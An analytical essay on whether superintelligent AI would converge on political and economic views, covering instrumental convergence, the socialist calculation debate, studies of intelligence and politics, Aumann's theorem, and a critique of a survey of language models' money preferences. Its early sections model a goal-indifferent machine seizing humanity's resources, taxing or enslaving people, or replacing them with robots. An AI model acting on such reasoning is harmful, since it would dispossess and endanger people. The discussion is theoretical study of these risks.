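Omohundro expects a self-improving machine to remove inconsistencies from its preferences until it behaves like a "rational economic agent". For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles, wasting time and fuel. A rational economic agent is only one whose preferences fit together and who pursues them efficiently, so a central planner could be one too, even though the term can suggest a particular kind of economics.

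### Property, trade and limited government

An agent that wants resources will want to keep the ones it has, but this doesn't mean it will believe in property rights. A burglar protects his own belongings while stealing other people's. Omohundro lists trade as one way to get resources that belong to others, along with manipulation, theft, domination and murder. Which of these a machine prefers will depend on the resources and risks each would involve.

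Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model this mathematically. They divide the universe into regions and consider an agent that cares what happens in only some of them. They prove that every optimal plan includes taking resources from a region the agent doesn't care about if doing so yields at least as many resources as it uses, and if those resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. In their simplest example, each region is a row of bits, and the agent can burn a bit in one region for energy to change a 0 to a 1 in another. If it doesn't care about the region where people live, it will usually burn everything there except perhaps one bit.

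Waser and the writer J. Storrs Hall both suggested that a powerful AI would be ethical because cooperation and trade are useful to everyone. In the model, the agent trades only while it gains more from trading than from taking. The asteroid belt holds far more energy than people do, but this doesn't protect them, because the agent can take both. Someone who expects the agent to leave us alone has to show that it would lose more than it gained by stripping the Earth.

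The case for convergence on property is better among rivals of similar strength, which the model barely covers. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI that could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity is less likely to win a conflict and has less reason to start one. Such an AI might respect property for the same reasons a medium-sized country respects its neighbours' borders.

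In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) extends the argument to machines that nobody can resist. His superintelligence cares nothing for people and wants their zinc to make paperclips. If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the machine buys the zinc. If it is too strong to punish but people can flee to a rival machine, it takes only part of what they have, provided it cares enough about the future. If they have nowhere to flee, it may still tax them instead of taking everything, because people who lose all they produce will produce little.

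Let S be the amount the machine gets by taking everything once, s the smaller amount it can take in each later year, and T the amount it could collect every year in tax. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much it values a unit next year compared with a unit now. Thompson shows that it prefers taxation if

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

With invented values of 100 for S, 10 for s and 40 for T, the right-hand side is 60/90, so the machine taxes people if it values next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be at least that patient.

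It might also limit its own power. If people trust a fixed tax schedule, or a rule that the machine must follow due process before it takes anything, they will invest more, which leaves more to tax. This is perhaps the closest anyone has come to showing that a ruler with almost any final goal would want limited government. But a liberal would find it hard to recognise this as liberalism, because the machine in this version never trades with anyone. Thompson also applies the same reasoning to slavery, where a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education as long as these raised output.

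This also requires that people be worth taxing. Thompson, like Murphy, appeals to comparative advantage, arguing that the machine's computing power might be better spent on interstellar engineering than on zinc. That could be true for a while. But if robots on the same land could give the machine 60 units a year after all costs, it would do better to replace people than to collect 40 from them in tax, however patient it was.

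Thompson's last case is more hopeful, since it gives weak people something to bargain with. A machine that has only one chance to take zinc can't steal zinc that nobody has mined yet. People could therefore produce only enough for themselves until the machine pays them in advance. But the machine in the model can only steal, trade or ignore people, while a real one might force them to work.

### Two incomes and three agents

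Suppose two people earn 100 and 20, and a policy would change this to 85 and 30. Three agents are certain of these figures.

The first wants the highest total income. It rejects the policy, because the total would fall from 120 to 115.

The second agent adds up the natural logarithms of the incomes. A logarithm rises by the same amount whenever an income doubles, so this agent gives more weight to an extra 10 for the poorer person than for the richer one. The policy would raise the sum from 7.60 to 7.84, so the agent accepts it.

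The third forbids taking anyone's property without consent. It rejects the policy whatever the sums are.

The first two agents could still come to agree if they learned more. If they discovered that the higher earner would respond to the policy by working less and end up with 65 instead of 85, the sum of the logarithms would be 7.58, and the second agent would reject the policy too. If they discovered instead that the poorer person would use the money for training and end up with 40 instead of 30, the total would be 125, and the first agent would accept it. Neither discovery would change the third agent's view, but other facts might. For example, if the higher earner got the 100 by fraud, the policy might be returning property to its owner.

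Knowledge can settle a political argument when one policy is better by every standard that either side holds. Nobody knows how many real arguments are like this. Economists and voters often defend policies by their effects, which suggests there may be quite a few, and a superintelligence would be very good at finding them. It would also find arguments in which both sides were already right about the effects, and learning more about those effects would not settle them.

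A machine with an alien goal would judge a policy by different criteria than people do. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would compare two income distributions by how much steel each led to.

### Who gains from scarce money

Hayes argued for Bitcoin by imagining an AI with savings to protect. Agents in other financial positions have different reasons to want money scarce or plentiful.

A saver benefits when the currency they hold is scarce. If the issuer doubles the supply and prices eventually double, 1,000 units in a savings account will buy half as much as before.

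The issuer of a currency gains because it can create new units at almost no cost and spend them before prices have fully risen. It has some reason for restraint, since people abandon a currency that loses value too quickly.

A borrower gains from inflation that the lender didn't expect. Suppose someone borrows 100 for a year at 5% interest, and both sides expect prices to rise by 2%. The lender expects the repayment of 105 to buy what about 103 would have bought at the start. If prices rise by 10% instead, it buys only what about 95 would have bought. A lender who had expected 10% inflation would have asked for about 13% interest.

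An agent that rules alone may not need money. Omohundro describes how a rational system would divide its resources internally. It would move energy or hardware between its parts until an extra unit would be equally useful everywhere, and no part would have to pay another. A very large machine might find it convenient to give its parts budgets in some kind of token, but it would issue this currency itself and could create as much as it liked.

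The prediction that a superintelligence would choose hard money therefore depends on several assumptions about its circumstances. It must live among other agents whose goods it can't simply take. It must hold more money than it owes, and be unable to get others to accept a currency it issues. Money must also be a better store of value for it than chips or power stations, which it could use in the meantime. The assumption about debt is doubtful, because companies borrow heavily to build data centres, and an AI that took over such a company would owe dollars.

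Even if all of this were true of a machine, it might not want to abolish fiat money. A saver does best by holding a currency that keeps its value and borrowing in one that loses value, which is possible only while governments keep issuing the second kind. Such a machine would own a lot of Bitcoin and have a reason to want everyone else to keep using dollars.

### Could a superintelligence plan an economy?

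The debate over central planning is probably the best example of a political dispute that greater intelligence could settle. Economists have argued for about a century over whether a planned economy can work as well as a market, and much of their disagreement is factual.

Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, argued that a socialist state can't plan an economy rationally. It could easily see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, but it would struggle to decide whether to use a river for hydroelectric power, extend a coal mine or make better use of the coal it already has. Each choice ties up labour, steel and machines that thousands of other projects could use. In a market, prices roughly reflect the value of those other uses. If the state owns all the steel and machines, nobody trades them, so they have no prices and planners can't tell whether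 a project is wasteful. A father can run a household without such calculations because he can see everything that happens in it, but Mises wrote that the mind of one man, "be it ever so cunning", is too weak to do the same for a modern economy.

A superintelligence is an obvious challenge to that last claim. Whether it refutes the whole argument depends on whether the real obstacle to planning is computing power, knowledge or incentives.

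The computing problem goes back to Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone, who showed before Mises wrote that a socialist economy could in principle find the right prices by solving a very large set of equations. Critics replied that nobody could solve so many. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that planners find the prices by trial and error instead, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand. In an essay published in 1967, two years after his death, he wrote that planners could now put the equations on a computer and have the solution "in less than a second", and that the market itself looked like a computing device from before electronics.

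Lange was too optimistic about the computers of the 1960s, and he conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any machine. A foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay repeats a joke by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko that a complete and consistent plan for the following year would be ready in 30,000 years. Computers are much faster now. Solving n linear equations by the textbook method takes very roughly n³ steps, so a million equations need about 10<sup>18</sup> steps. The fastest supercomputers can perform that many in a second or so. A hundred million equations would take a million times as long, or about twelve days, but much faster methods exist for economies in which most products directly use only a few others. Real economies aren't linear, which makes the problem harder. Still, Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*,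 argued that computers available at the time could handle a plan that measured costs in hours of labour, and a superintelligence could probably manage the computation.

But many of Mises's defenders think the number of equations was never the main problem. Cottrell and Cockshott describe two histories of the debate. In the version that most economists accepted after the Second World War, Lange won. In the later version, which they associate with Don Lavoie, the two sides were addressing different questions. Lange asked how planners could find the right prices when tastes and techniques were given, while Mises and Hayek asked how an economy copes when both keep changing. On Lavoie's view, the planners' problem is that they can't write the equations down to begin with.

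*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the classic account of this problem, known as the problem of knowledge. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on is about particular circumstances rather than scientific or general. One person knows that a cargo ship is about to sail half empty, and another knows that a machine in a particular workshop is idle. Hayek thought that such knowledge could not reach a central planner as statistics, because statistics lump together things whose differences matter. Prices let people act on this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing about the closure.

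A superintelligence could collect far more information than a planning office could in 1945. It could read every firm's stock records directly instead of relying on statistics, and it would know about the half-empty ship as soon as the shipper did. Some knowledge is harder to collect because it doesn't exist until somebody has to make a choice. A café owner may have no idea what she would pay for a second room until the shop next door becomes vacant. Whether a superintelligence could predict her decision better than she could is a factual question that nobody can answer yet.

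Incentives would remain a problem even for planners who could compute everything. In his objection to Lange, as summarised in an introduction to the same edition of Mises's essay, Hayek asked what would motivate the heads of state enterprises and who would stop them from cheating. The Soviet Union set an enterprise's planned profit as a percentage of its costs, so managers who spent more earned more. Machines that shared the planner's goal could replace those managers and would have no reason to pad their costs. People would still have reasons to mislead the planner, for example by exaggerating their needs if it gave out flats according to need. Somebody would also have to make sure the planner kept serving the public.

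Both sides can therefore argue that AI supports their view. A socialist can say that it solves the planning equations, gathers the knowledge and replaces the dishonest manager. A free-marketeer can say that it also gives every firm an expert adviser with local knowledge, so products and plans will change faster and make the economy harder to plan. A planner with today's computers might manage the economy of 1970 quite well, but would have to manage today's economy instead. The free-marketeer can add that nobody should want to depend on a single planner that powerful.

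Whether central planning would be more efficient than markets in a world with superintelligence may depend on how intelligence is distributed. If one machine were far more capable than everyone else combined, it could probably model the rest of the economy well enough to plan it. If there were millions of machines of similar ability, each would know things the others didn't, and Hayek's argument would apply to them as it applies to people.

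Hayek conceded that a single mind with all the relevant information could in theory reach the same result as a market, but argued that it would have to give each scarce resource a number reflecting its importance to the whole plan. These numbers would work much like prices, although nobody would own or sell anything. Hayek's admirers could cite such a system as proof that prices are necessary, while socialists could cite it as proof that an economy can do without private owners.

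A complete answer about efficiency would not end the political argument either, because an economy is efficient only relative to some aim. Mises left the choice between more wine and more oil to the people concerned. Lange's long-term planner has to choose an objective, such as the largest possible rise in national income, before it can calculate anything, and Lange noted that every change in prices benefits some groups and hurts others. Cottrell and Cockshott take Mises's problem to be how to get the most useful effect from given resources, and they ask, "Useful effect for whom, as defined by whom?" Suppose a superintelligence reported that planning would raise output by 8% and narrow the gap between rich and poor, but would leave people with less choice over their work. That would settle most of the dispute between Mises and Lange, but voters could still disagree about whether to accept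 the trade-off.

### Sorting the claims

Political slogans often combine a factual claim with a moral one. "Inflation is theft" combines the claim that inflation moves purchasing power away from people who hold money with the claim that this wrongs them. Economists can check only the first claim. "Profit is exploitation" similarly combines a claim about who receives the value that workers produce with a claim about who ought to receive it.

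The table sorts some typical claims in the same way and adds a column for instrumental claims (that anyone with a certain goal should use a certain means). Some claims in the factual column may be false.

| Ideology | Factual | Instrumental | Evaluative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard money | Governments that can issue money freely eventually issue too much. | An agent that saves in money and can't issue it should hold a scarce kind. | The state should not reduce the value of people's savings, even to end a recession. |
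| Free markets | Prices make use of knowledge that no planner could collect. | A country that wants high output should rely on private firms. | Taking people's property without consent is wrong even when most people benefit. |
| Anarchism | Large societies can keep order without a state. | People who fear a seizure of power should spread power widely. | Nobody has a right to rule anybody else. |
| Socialism | Publicly owned industry can be as productive as private industry. | A country that wants equal incomes should change who owns capital, not just who pays tax. | Large inequalities are unjust even when everyone has enough. |
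| Progressive politics | Discrimination causes much of the difference in pay between social groups. | A country that wants less child poverty should pay benefits to parents. | Society should give priority to people who start with the least. |
| Conservatism | Long-established institutions usually work better than their replacements. | A country that wants stable communities should change its laws slowly. | People owe more to their own country than to strangers. |
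| Utilitarianism | Extra money does more for a poor person's well-being than for a rich person's. | A donor who wants to relieve suffering should choose charities by their measured results. | Everyone's well-being counts equally, and the best act produces the most of it. |

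## Whether able and informed people converge in politics

Humans are the only minds whose abilities and politics anyone has compared over a long period. If intelligence led to one political view, more intelligent people should hold that view more often, and the most intelligent people should disagree with one another less than others do. Most studies look only at averages, so they could find that more intelligent people favour free markets, for example, even if those people disagree with one another as much as others do.

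### Intelligence

Caplan found in *What Makes People Think Like Economists?* (2001) that education was the best predictor of whether a non-economist shared the beliefs of the average economist. In *Intelligence makes people think like economists* (2010), he and Stephen Miller examined whether education was partly a stand-in for intelligence. They used the General Social Survey, which questions representative samples of American adults and includes a ten-word vocabulary test. When they took scores on this test into account, the apparent effect of education fell sharply, and intelligence became the strongest predictor.

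*Intelligence Makes People Think Like Economists*, Caplan's own summary on Econlib, adds that intelligence was the best predictor of thinking like an economist only overall. It strongly affected beliefs about markets, foreigners, jobs and whether the economy is in decline, but another factor predicted each of these beliefs better. For instance, party, ideology and being male were better predictors of hostility to markets.

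Caplan and Miller treat the agreement between economists and intelligent laypeople as a reason to think that economists are right. An article in The Psychologist describes a relevant objection by Shane Frederick, who studies decision-making. Frederick thought it sensible to copy more able people in financial matters, but for someone choosing between an apple and an orange, "Einstein's preference for apples seems irrelevant". Caplan and Miller agree with him, but some of the survey's questions also seem to depend largely on preference. For example, more intelligent respondents tended to reject the statement that government has a responsibility to provide a job for everyone who wants one, and that judgment is at least partly about what governments owe people.

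Progressives can cite the same survey. Respondents with larger vocabularies were more accepting of homosexuality, abortion and legal marijuana, and more willing to let communists and racists speak in their community. On scales that combine several questions, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the vocabulary test (equivalent to 15 IQ points) were 0.35 standard deviations less socially conservative and 0.34 less in favour of state intervention in the economy. Adjusting for income, education, race and other characteristics reduces those figures to 0.26 and 0.21. The social scale covers 3,220 people and the economic one 1,247. Libertarians would like both results, socialists only the first and traditional conservatives only the second.

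Other research supports the social result more firmly than the economic one. Onraet and colleagues (2015) pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of about −0.20 between cognitive ability and right-wing attitudes, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. According to the blog Nintil, their measures overlap heavily with social conservatism and have little to do with conservatism as conservative philosophers define it. Jedinger and Burger (2021), in *Do Smarter People Have More Conservative Economic Attitudes?*, pooled 20 results covering 46,426 people and found a correlation of 0.07 between cognitive ability and economic conservatism. That accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in people's views, and the individual results differed greatly.

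British data show a stronger link between intelligence and economic conservatism. *Does intelligence predict increased support for economic conservatism?* followed two groups of more than 7,100 people each from childhood. People who scored one standard deviation higher on intelligence tests at age 10 or 11 were, on average, more economically conservative in their early thirties, by 0.20 standard deviations in one group and 0.26 in the other. The paper attributes this to self-interest, since able and educated people have more to gain from markets.

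If self-interest is the explanation, able people who grew up poor might move in the opposite direction. Rafael Ahlskog, a political scientist at Uppsala University, tested this with Swedish fraternal twins born between 1943 and 1958, as Petrova (2026) reports in *Class background influences whether genetic predisposition for intelligence drives you left or right*. Ahlskog compared the twins in each pair on a polygenic index, a DNA-based score that predicts cognitive performance. Each fraternal twin inherits a random selection of their parents' genes, so political differences that correlate with the index are probably caused by those genes rather than by upbringing.

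On average, the index had practically no effect on economic views. But a higher index led to more left-wing views among twins from poorer families and more right-wing views among twins from affluent ones. Ahlskog attributes this to cognitive ability helping people work out which policies serve their own class. By that reasoning, a superintelligence, which has no childhood class, would favour whatever arrangements suited its own position.

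On social issues, by contrast, a higher index went with less conservatism among both rich and poor twins. Edwards and colleagues found something similar in *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (2024), a study of more than 300 American families with biological or adopted children. Within families, the sibling with the higher IQ tended to be more socially liberal and less authoritarian, even after the researchers adjusted for socioeconomic differences. Comparing siblings rules out the possibility that clever children are liberal only because clever parents raise them that way. This is probably the best human evidence that intelligence itself affects political views, and the effect is towards social liberalism.

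None of these results shows that able people agree with one another, and some evidence suggests that they don't. Chien-An Lin and Timothy Bates measured how far people's economic views were from the centre in either direction. They found that more intelligent people held more extreme views in two British samples of 700 and in a cohort of 11,563, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Cognitive ability predicts economic extremism* (2022). The blog's suggested explanation is that extreme views are complicated, so clever people are more likely to pick them up. In the United States, *Cognitive Ability, Cognitive Reflection, and Attitudes Towards Ideological Groups* (2024) found that people of higher ability favoured their own political side more and felt more animosity towards the other.

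### Information

Intelligent people can still be ignorant about politics, so some researchers have tried to estimate what the public would want if it knew more. In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), Scott Althaus used American surveys that asked for people's opinions and tested their political knowledge. Althaus estimated how opinions varied with knowledge among people of the same income, race, sex and so on, then predicted what each respondent would think if they had a top score on the knowledge test and everything else about them stayed the same. Adding up the predictions gives an estimate of informed public opinion.

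This imaginary public was more liberal than the real one on most social questions and more sympathetic to free markets. It wanted the United States to be more involved abroad but was slightly less keen on military force. No large American party offers that combination. The method assumes that people who learned more would come to think like similar people who already know more. That may not hold, because people who follow politics closely may also differ from their neighbours in personality or in whom they talk to, and no survey measures every relevant difference.

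Martin Gilens avoided this problem with an experiment in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001). He told a random selection of respondents that crime had been falling, and they became less keen to increase prison spending. Respondents who learned that foreign aid was less than 1% of government spending became less keen to cut it. So correct information does change political opinions, at least when it bears directly on the policy. Both facts pushed people to the left, but other facts, which a superintelligence would also know, could presumably have pushed them to the right.

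Knowing more may also make people's politics fit their temperament better. *Genes, Ideology, and Sophistication* (2021) used the Minnesota Twin Study to estimate the heritability of social and political conservatism, meaning the share of the differences between people that is associated with genetic differences. Heritability was 74% among the best-informed fifth of the public and 29% among the least-informed half. Genes presumably affect politics through traits such as openness to new experience, since they can't contain opinions about tariffs or immigration. An informed person knows which party and policies go with those traits. If so, information helps people find the politics that suits them, which differs from person to person.

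The effect of schooling on political views depends on where and when people went to school. A study of Danish twins born between 1970 and 1989 found that education made people slightly more conservative about economics and had no effect on their social views. Ahlskog (2023) repeated the comparison with older Swedish twins in *It Matters What and Where We Measure*. In identical pairs, an extra standard deviation of education had no clear effect on economic views but reduced social conservatism by 0.14 standard deviations, mainly on questions about immigration and multiculturalism. Ahlskog thinks the most likely reason is that many of the Swedes were students during the revolts of the late 1960s and early 1970s. If education simply led people to the political truth, it should have changed Danish and Swedish views in much the same way.

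### Numeracy and polarisation

Dan Kahan and colleagues asked about a thousand Americans to interpret the results of an invented experiment with a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The cream seems to have done harm, because 75% of those who used it improved, against 84% of those who didn't. At a glance it seems to work, because 223 is the largest number. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self government* reports that people with high numeracy (skill with numbers and a readiness to use it) got this right much more often than others.

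Other participants saw the same numbers, but with the cream replaced by a ban on carrying concealed handguns and the rash by crime. Some saw a table that supported the ban, and others saw one that counted against it. Highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. For less numerate partisans, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, doing the arithmetic only when the obvious answer doesn't suit them.

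If this were right, it would count against the idea that intelligence produces political agreement. Better reasoners would be better at justifying what they already believe, and a superintelligence that began with a political commitment might be very good at defending it.

The finding has not held up well. *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* found that people's politics influenced how they read the data, but not that the most numerate were the most biased. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested a large probability sample of Americans on five contentious issues. Participants again did better when the correct answer suited their side. But more numerate participants were more accurate whether or not the answer suited them, and the study found no sign that numeracy increased the bias.

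On current evidence, skill with numbers helps people of every party read a table of data, though everyone remains somewhat biased. This mildly supports the expectation that superintelligences would agree about facts. It is weaker evidence about politics as a whole, because few political arguments are about a single table that both sides can see.

### Economists and philosophers

Experts are able and informed, and have spent years studying the questions in their field. Roger Gordon and Gordon Dahl, in *Views among Economists* (2013), examined the answers of 41 economists from leading American universities to 80 questions about policy. The economists came close to full agreement on questions with a large research literature. They differed more where evidence was thin, but didn't divide into liberal and conservative camps. One would expect this pattern if evidence were gradually settling factual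 disputes.

Outside the panel, economists' politics are easier to detect. For *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu trained a program to predict economists' political leanings from the phrases in their papers, then compared these leanings with the papers' numerical results. One result was how much high earners reduce their reported income when tax rates rise, which determines how high a top tax rate can usefully go. The best top rate is 84% using the most left-wing economists' estimates and 58% using the most right-wing economists' estimates. Politics may influence the estimates, or economists may adopt the politics that their estimates support, but in either case professional training has not removed the connection.

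Javdani and Chang tested one kind of bias directly, in an experiment with 2,425 economists in 19 countries. They showed everyone the same statements but randomly varied the names the statements were attributed to. Economists agreed less with a statement when it was attributed to someone outside the mainstream of the profession. Some of the agreement among economists may therefore be deference to mainstream figures.

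Philosophers disagree far more, at least about the foundations of ethics. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, 32% of respondents accepted or leaned towards deontology, which centres on duties and rights. Consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, got 31%, and virtue ethics, which centres on good character, got 37%. (Respondents could endorse more than one.) No theory has a majority, even among people who know the arguments well. Someone who expects a superintelligence to be a utilitarian can't point to a trend among experts the way a climate scientist can. Parfit hoped the theories would converge after much more reflection, and the survey doesn't rule that out.

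In the same survey, about 53% of philosophers favoured socialism and 29% favoured capitalism. A socialist could cite this just as Caplan and Miller cite the economists. Each side can fairly object to the other's experts, because philosophers don't study how economies work and economists don't study justice.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

There is also a mathematical argument that ideal thinkers can't disagree. Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) considers two agents with the same prior, meaning they assign the same probabilities before seeing any evidence. The agents then learn different things and update correctly. Aumann proved that if their new probabilities for some claim are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because each agent must know the other's probability, know that the other knows this, and so on without end.

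Suppose Anna and Ben both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a higher minimum wage will reduce employment. Anna reads a study whose result is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so she moves to 80%. Ben reads an independent study whose result is twice as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, so he moves to 33%. When they tell each other their new figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. The two results together are twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so Anna and Ben both move to 67%.

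The proof uses the set M of situations that remain possible given everything that is common knowledge between Anna and Ben. Anna's evidence divides M into separate cases. Her probability for the claim, p, is common knowledge, so it must be p in every case, and the probability of the claim given M is therefore also p. The same reasoning about Ben's evidence shows that the probability of the claim given M is q. But Anna and Ben have the same prior, so the claim has only one probability given M, and p = q.

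Their agreement depends mostly on the assumption of a shared prior. If Ben had started at 20% instead of 50%, he would have ended at 33% after both studies and Anna at 67%, even though they had all the same evidence. Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires everyone to have the same prior, and machines with different designs might well start from different ones. Agents with different priors usually converge when they have a lot of evidence, provided neither began by ruling out the truth. But there is very little evidence on some political questions, such as how a world government would behave after two centuries.

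The theorem also concerns probabilities, not what people want. Anna and Ben could agree on 67% and still vote differently, because Anna cares more about workers who would lose their jobs and Ben cares more about those who would get a raise. A moral realist can answer that "this wage is unjust" is a claim like any other, with a probability of being true. The theorem would then cover it, but only for agents who also share a prior about morality. If that prior were bad enough, they could agree on something false. The theorem also wouldn't guarantee that they cared whether the wage was unjust, even if they were right about it.

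### From able humans to a superintelligence

When able people agree, it may be because they are alike in other ways. They all have human brains and feelings, and they tend to go to the same universities, hold similar jobs and read one another's work. The studies of siblings and twins control for family background, but every subject grew up in a rich Western country in the twentieth century or later. In the early twentieth century, many leading scientists and intellectuals on both the left and the right supported eugenics, so a survey of intelligent people at the time might have suggested that a superior mind would favour it.

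Disagreement among able people is not strong evidence against convergence either. Humans have short lives and limited memories, and can read only a tiny part of what others have written about any large question. They also have friends and careers to lose if they change sides. Geologists argued for decades about whether continents move, and nearly all came to agree in the 1960s, when they got good data from the sea floor. An observer in 1930 would have been wrong to conclude that the question had no answer. A superintelligence might settle the remaining disputes in economics the same way.

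Evidence from the sea floor helped geologists agree that continents move, but it is harder to say what could bring similar agreement in ethics. Geologists already agreed on roughly what would count as evidence, whereas Kantians and utilitarians do not, and they would interpret most new discoveries according to the view they already hold. A more intelligent thinker might find an argument that nobody has thought of, but the human record gives little indication of which side that argument would favour.

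Authors also can't simply extend the human trends to a superintelligence. Taken literally, Jedinger and Burger's correlation of 0.07 implies that a mind would have to be about 14 standard deviations more able than average to be one standard deviation more conservative about economics. No human has been that far above average, so nobody knows whether the trend continues that far. And if Ahlskog's Swedish results are right, even the direction of the trend depends on whether a person's parents were rich, so it is unclear which direction would apply to an AI.

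## Which money language models choose

For *Which money do AI agents prefer?*, published by the Bitcoin Policy Institute in March 2026, Luke Danielian and three colleagues put 28 questions about money to 36 language models. They suggest that models "increasingly converge on Bitcoin" as their analytical ability grows. People make the same kind of claim about superintelligence, which researchers cannot survey, but readers can check this one because it comes with data.

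### The study and its results

The institute is a nonprofit organisation that studies Bitcoin and its consequences for policy. It tested models from six developers and told each model to act as an AI agent that manages its own finances. The questions cover saving, setting prices, making payments and settling debts, with seven on each topic. In one, the agent has earned 100,000 units of value and must store them for five years without losing purchasing power. The questions offered no list of options, so the models could name any kind of money.

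The researchers asked each model every question nine times, once for each combination of three temperatures, which control how random a model's answers are, and three seeds, which fix how the random choices turn out. This produced 252 answers per model and 9,072 in total. According to the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Methodology*, a separate copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models tested, then sorted each answer by the kind of money it mainly favoured.

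| Use of money | Bitcoin | Stablecoins | Fiat and bank money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | 79.1% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Setting prices | 47.0% | 29.5% | 15.7% |
| Making payments | 36.0% | 53.2% | 5.1% |
| Settling debts | 30.9% | 43.4% | 8.8% |
| All answers | 48.3% | 33.2% | 8.9% |

The remaining answers were other cryptocurrencies, tokens that represent assets such as gold, units of energy or computing power, or no clear choice. The energy and computing units came up 86 times, always as a way of setting prices. No model chose them for saving, although Hayes's imaginary AI saves mainly to buy electricity later.

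The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Study* (2026), a press release, reports that more than 90% of answers favoured "digitally-native money" over traditional fiat. That figure counts stablecoins together with Bitcoin. But most stablecoins track the dollar, so their holders lose purchasing power when the dollar does, which hard-money advocates want to avoid. Grouping stablecoins with fiat instead gives the two a combined 42.1% of all answers, against Bitcoin's 48.3%. Together they lead for payments (58.3%) and settling debts (52.2%), and come close to Bitcoin for setting prices (45.2% against 47.0%). The institute's grouping helps show whether AIs will use banks or digital tokens, but it is misleading about whether they reject state money.

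Bitcoin's overall lead also depends on which models the institute tested. Twelve of the 36 are versions of Anthropic's Claude, which together chose Bitcoin in 68.0% of their answers, while OpenAI's five models chose it in 25.9%. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Models* gives the counts for each model, so readers can recalculate the totals without Claude. The other 24 models chose stablecoins in 41.3% of their answers and Bitcoin in 38.4%, and stablecoins and fiat together made up 52.6%. The result for saving is much more secure, because Bitcoin's lead there is very large and the institute reports that it held across all six developers.

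### Whether smarter models prefer Bitcoin

The claim that smarter models prefer Bitcoin rests mainly on four versions of Claude. Claude 3 Haiku chose Bitcoin in 41.3% of its answers, Claude 3.5 Haiku in 82.1%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 89.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 91.3%. These are only four of the twelve Claude models in the study. Anthropic makes them in three sizes, with Haiku the smallest and Opus the largest, and newer versions have higher numbers. The full set of Bitcoin percentages looks like this:

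| | 3 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 4 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 41.3 | 82.1 | – | – | – | 23.8 | – |
| Sonnet | – | 61.5 | 65.9 | 89.7 | – | 88.5 | 52.0 |
| Opus | – | – | – | 73.0 | 69.8 | 91.3 | 76.6 |

Someone who picked Claude 3.5 Haiku, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.6 could show a fall from 82.1% to 73.0% to 52.0%, with each model newer than the last. The institute's reading has some support, since the Sonnet models did move towards Bitcoin between versions 3.5 and 4.5. But both of the 4.6 models moved away from it again. Size doesn't explain the pattern either. In version 3.5 the small model favoured Bitcoin more than the medium one did, and in version 4 the medium one favoured it more than the large one. (Haiku 4.5's low figure is partly due to the 36.9% of its answers that made no classifiable choice, often because it refused to play the part.)

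The trend is no clearer among other developers' models. The institute ranks all 36 models by a general intelligence score that combines many tests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scores highest, chose stablecoins in 56.7% of its answers and Bitcoin in 37.7%. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, chose Bitcoin in 50.0%. OpenAI's highest-rated model, GPT-5.2, chose Bitcoin in 18.3%, about half as often as the older GPT-4.1. The top four models chose Bitcoin in 46.1% of their answers on average, slightly below the average for all 36.

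The Bitcoin Policy Institute describes Gemini's result as "directly contradicting the idea that smarter models prefer Bitcoin". Yet its press release says the preference for Bitcoin "rose with model capability", and its main page presents this as a finding.

The institute also suggests that models arrive at Bitcoin by "reasoning from first principles about money". If so, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, should choose it more often than other models, but they chose it less often. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, chose Bitcoin in 32.1% of its answers, while its three chat models chose it in 56% to 60%. MiniMax's four reasoning models chose it in 26% to 35%, and its one model without extended reasoning, built for dialogue and roleplay, chose it in 53.2%. These results are hard to reconcile with the institute's explanation, although they don't show that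 careful thought leads models away from Bitcoin, because reasoning models differ from chat models in other ways too.

The best models also disagree with one another, which they should not do if they are converging. Among the flagship models that the Bitcoin Policy Institute singles out, one from each of four developers, Claude Opus 4.6 chose Bitcoin in 76.6% of its answers, Grok 4 in 50.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 37.7% and GPT-5.2 in 18.3%. The institute acknowledges that the developer made more difference than model size, temperature or the type of question, and it attributes this to how the companies train their models. That seems right, but it means that a model's developer predicts its choice of money better than its intelligence does.

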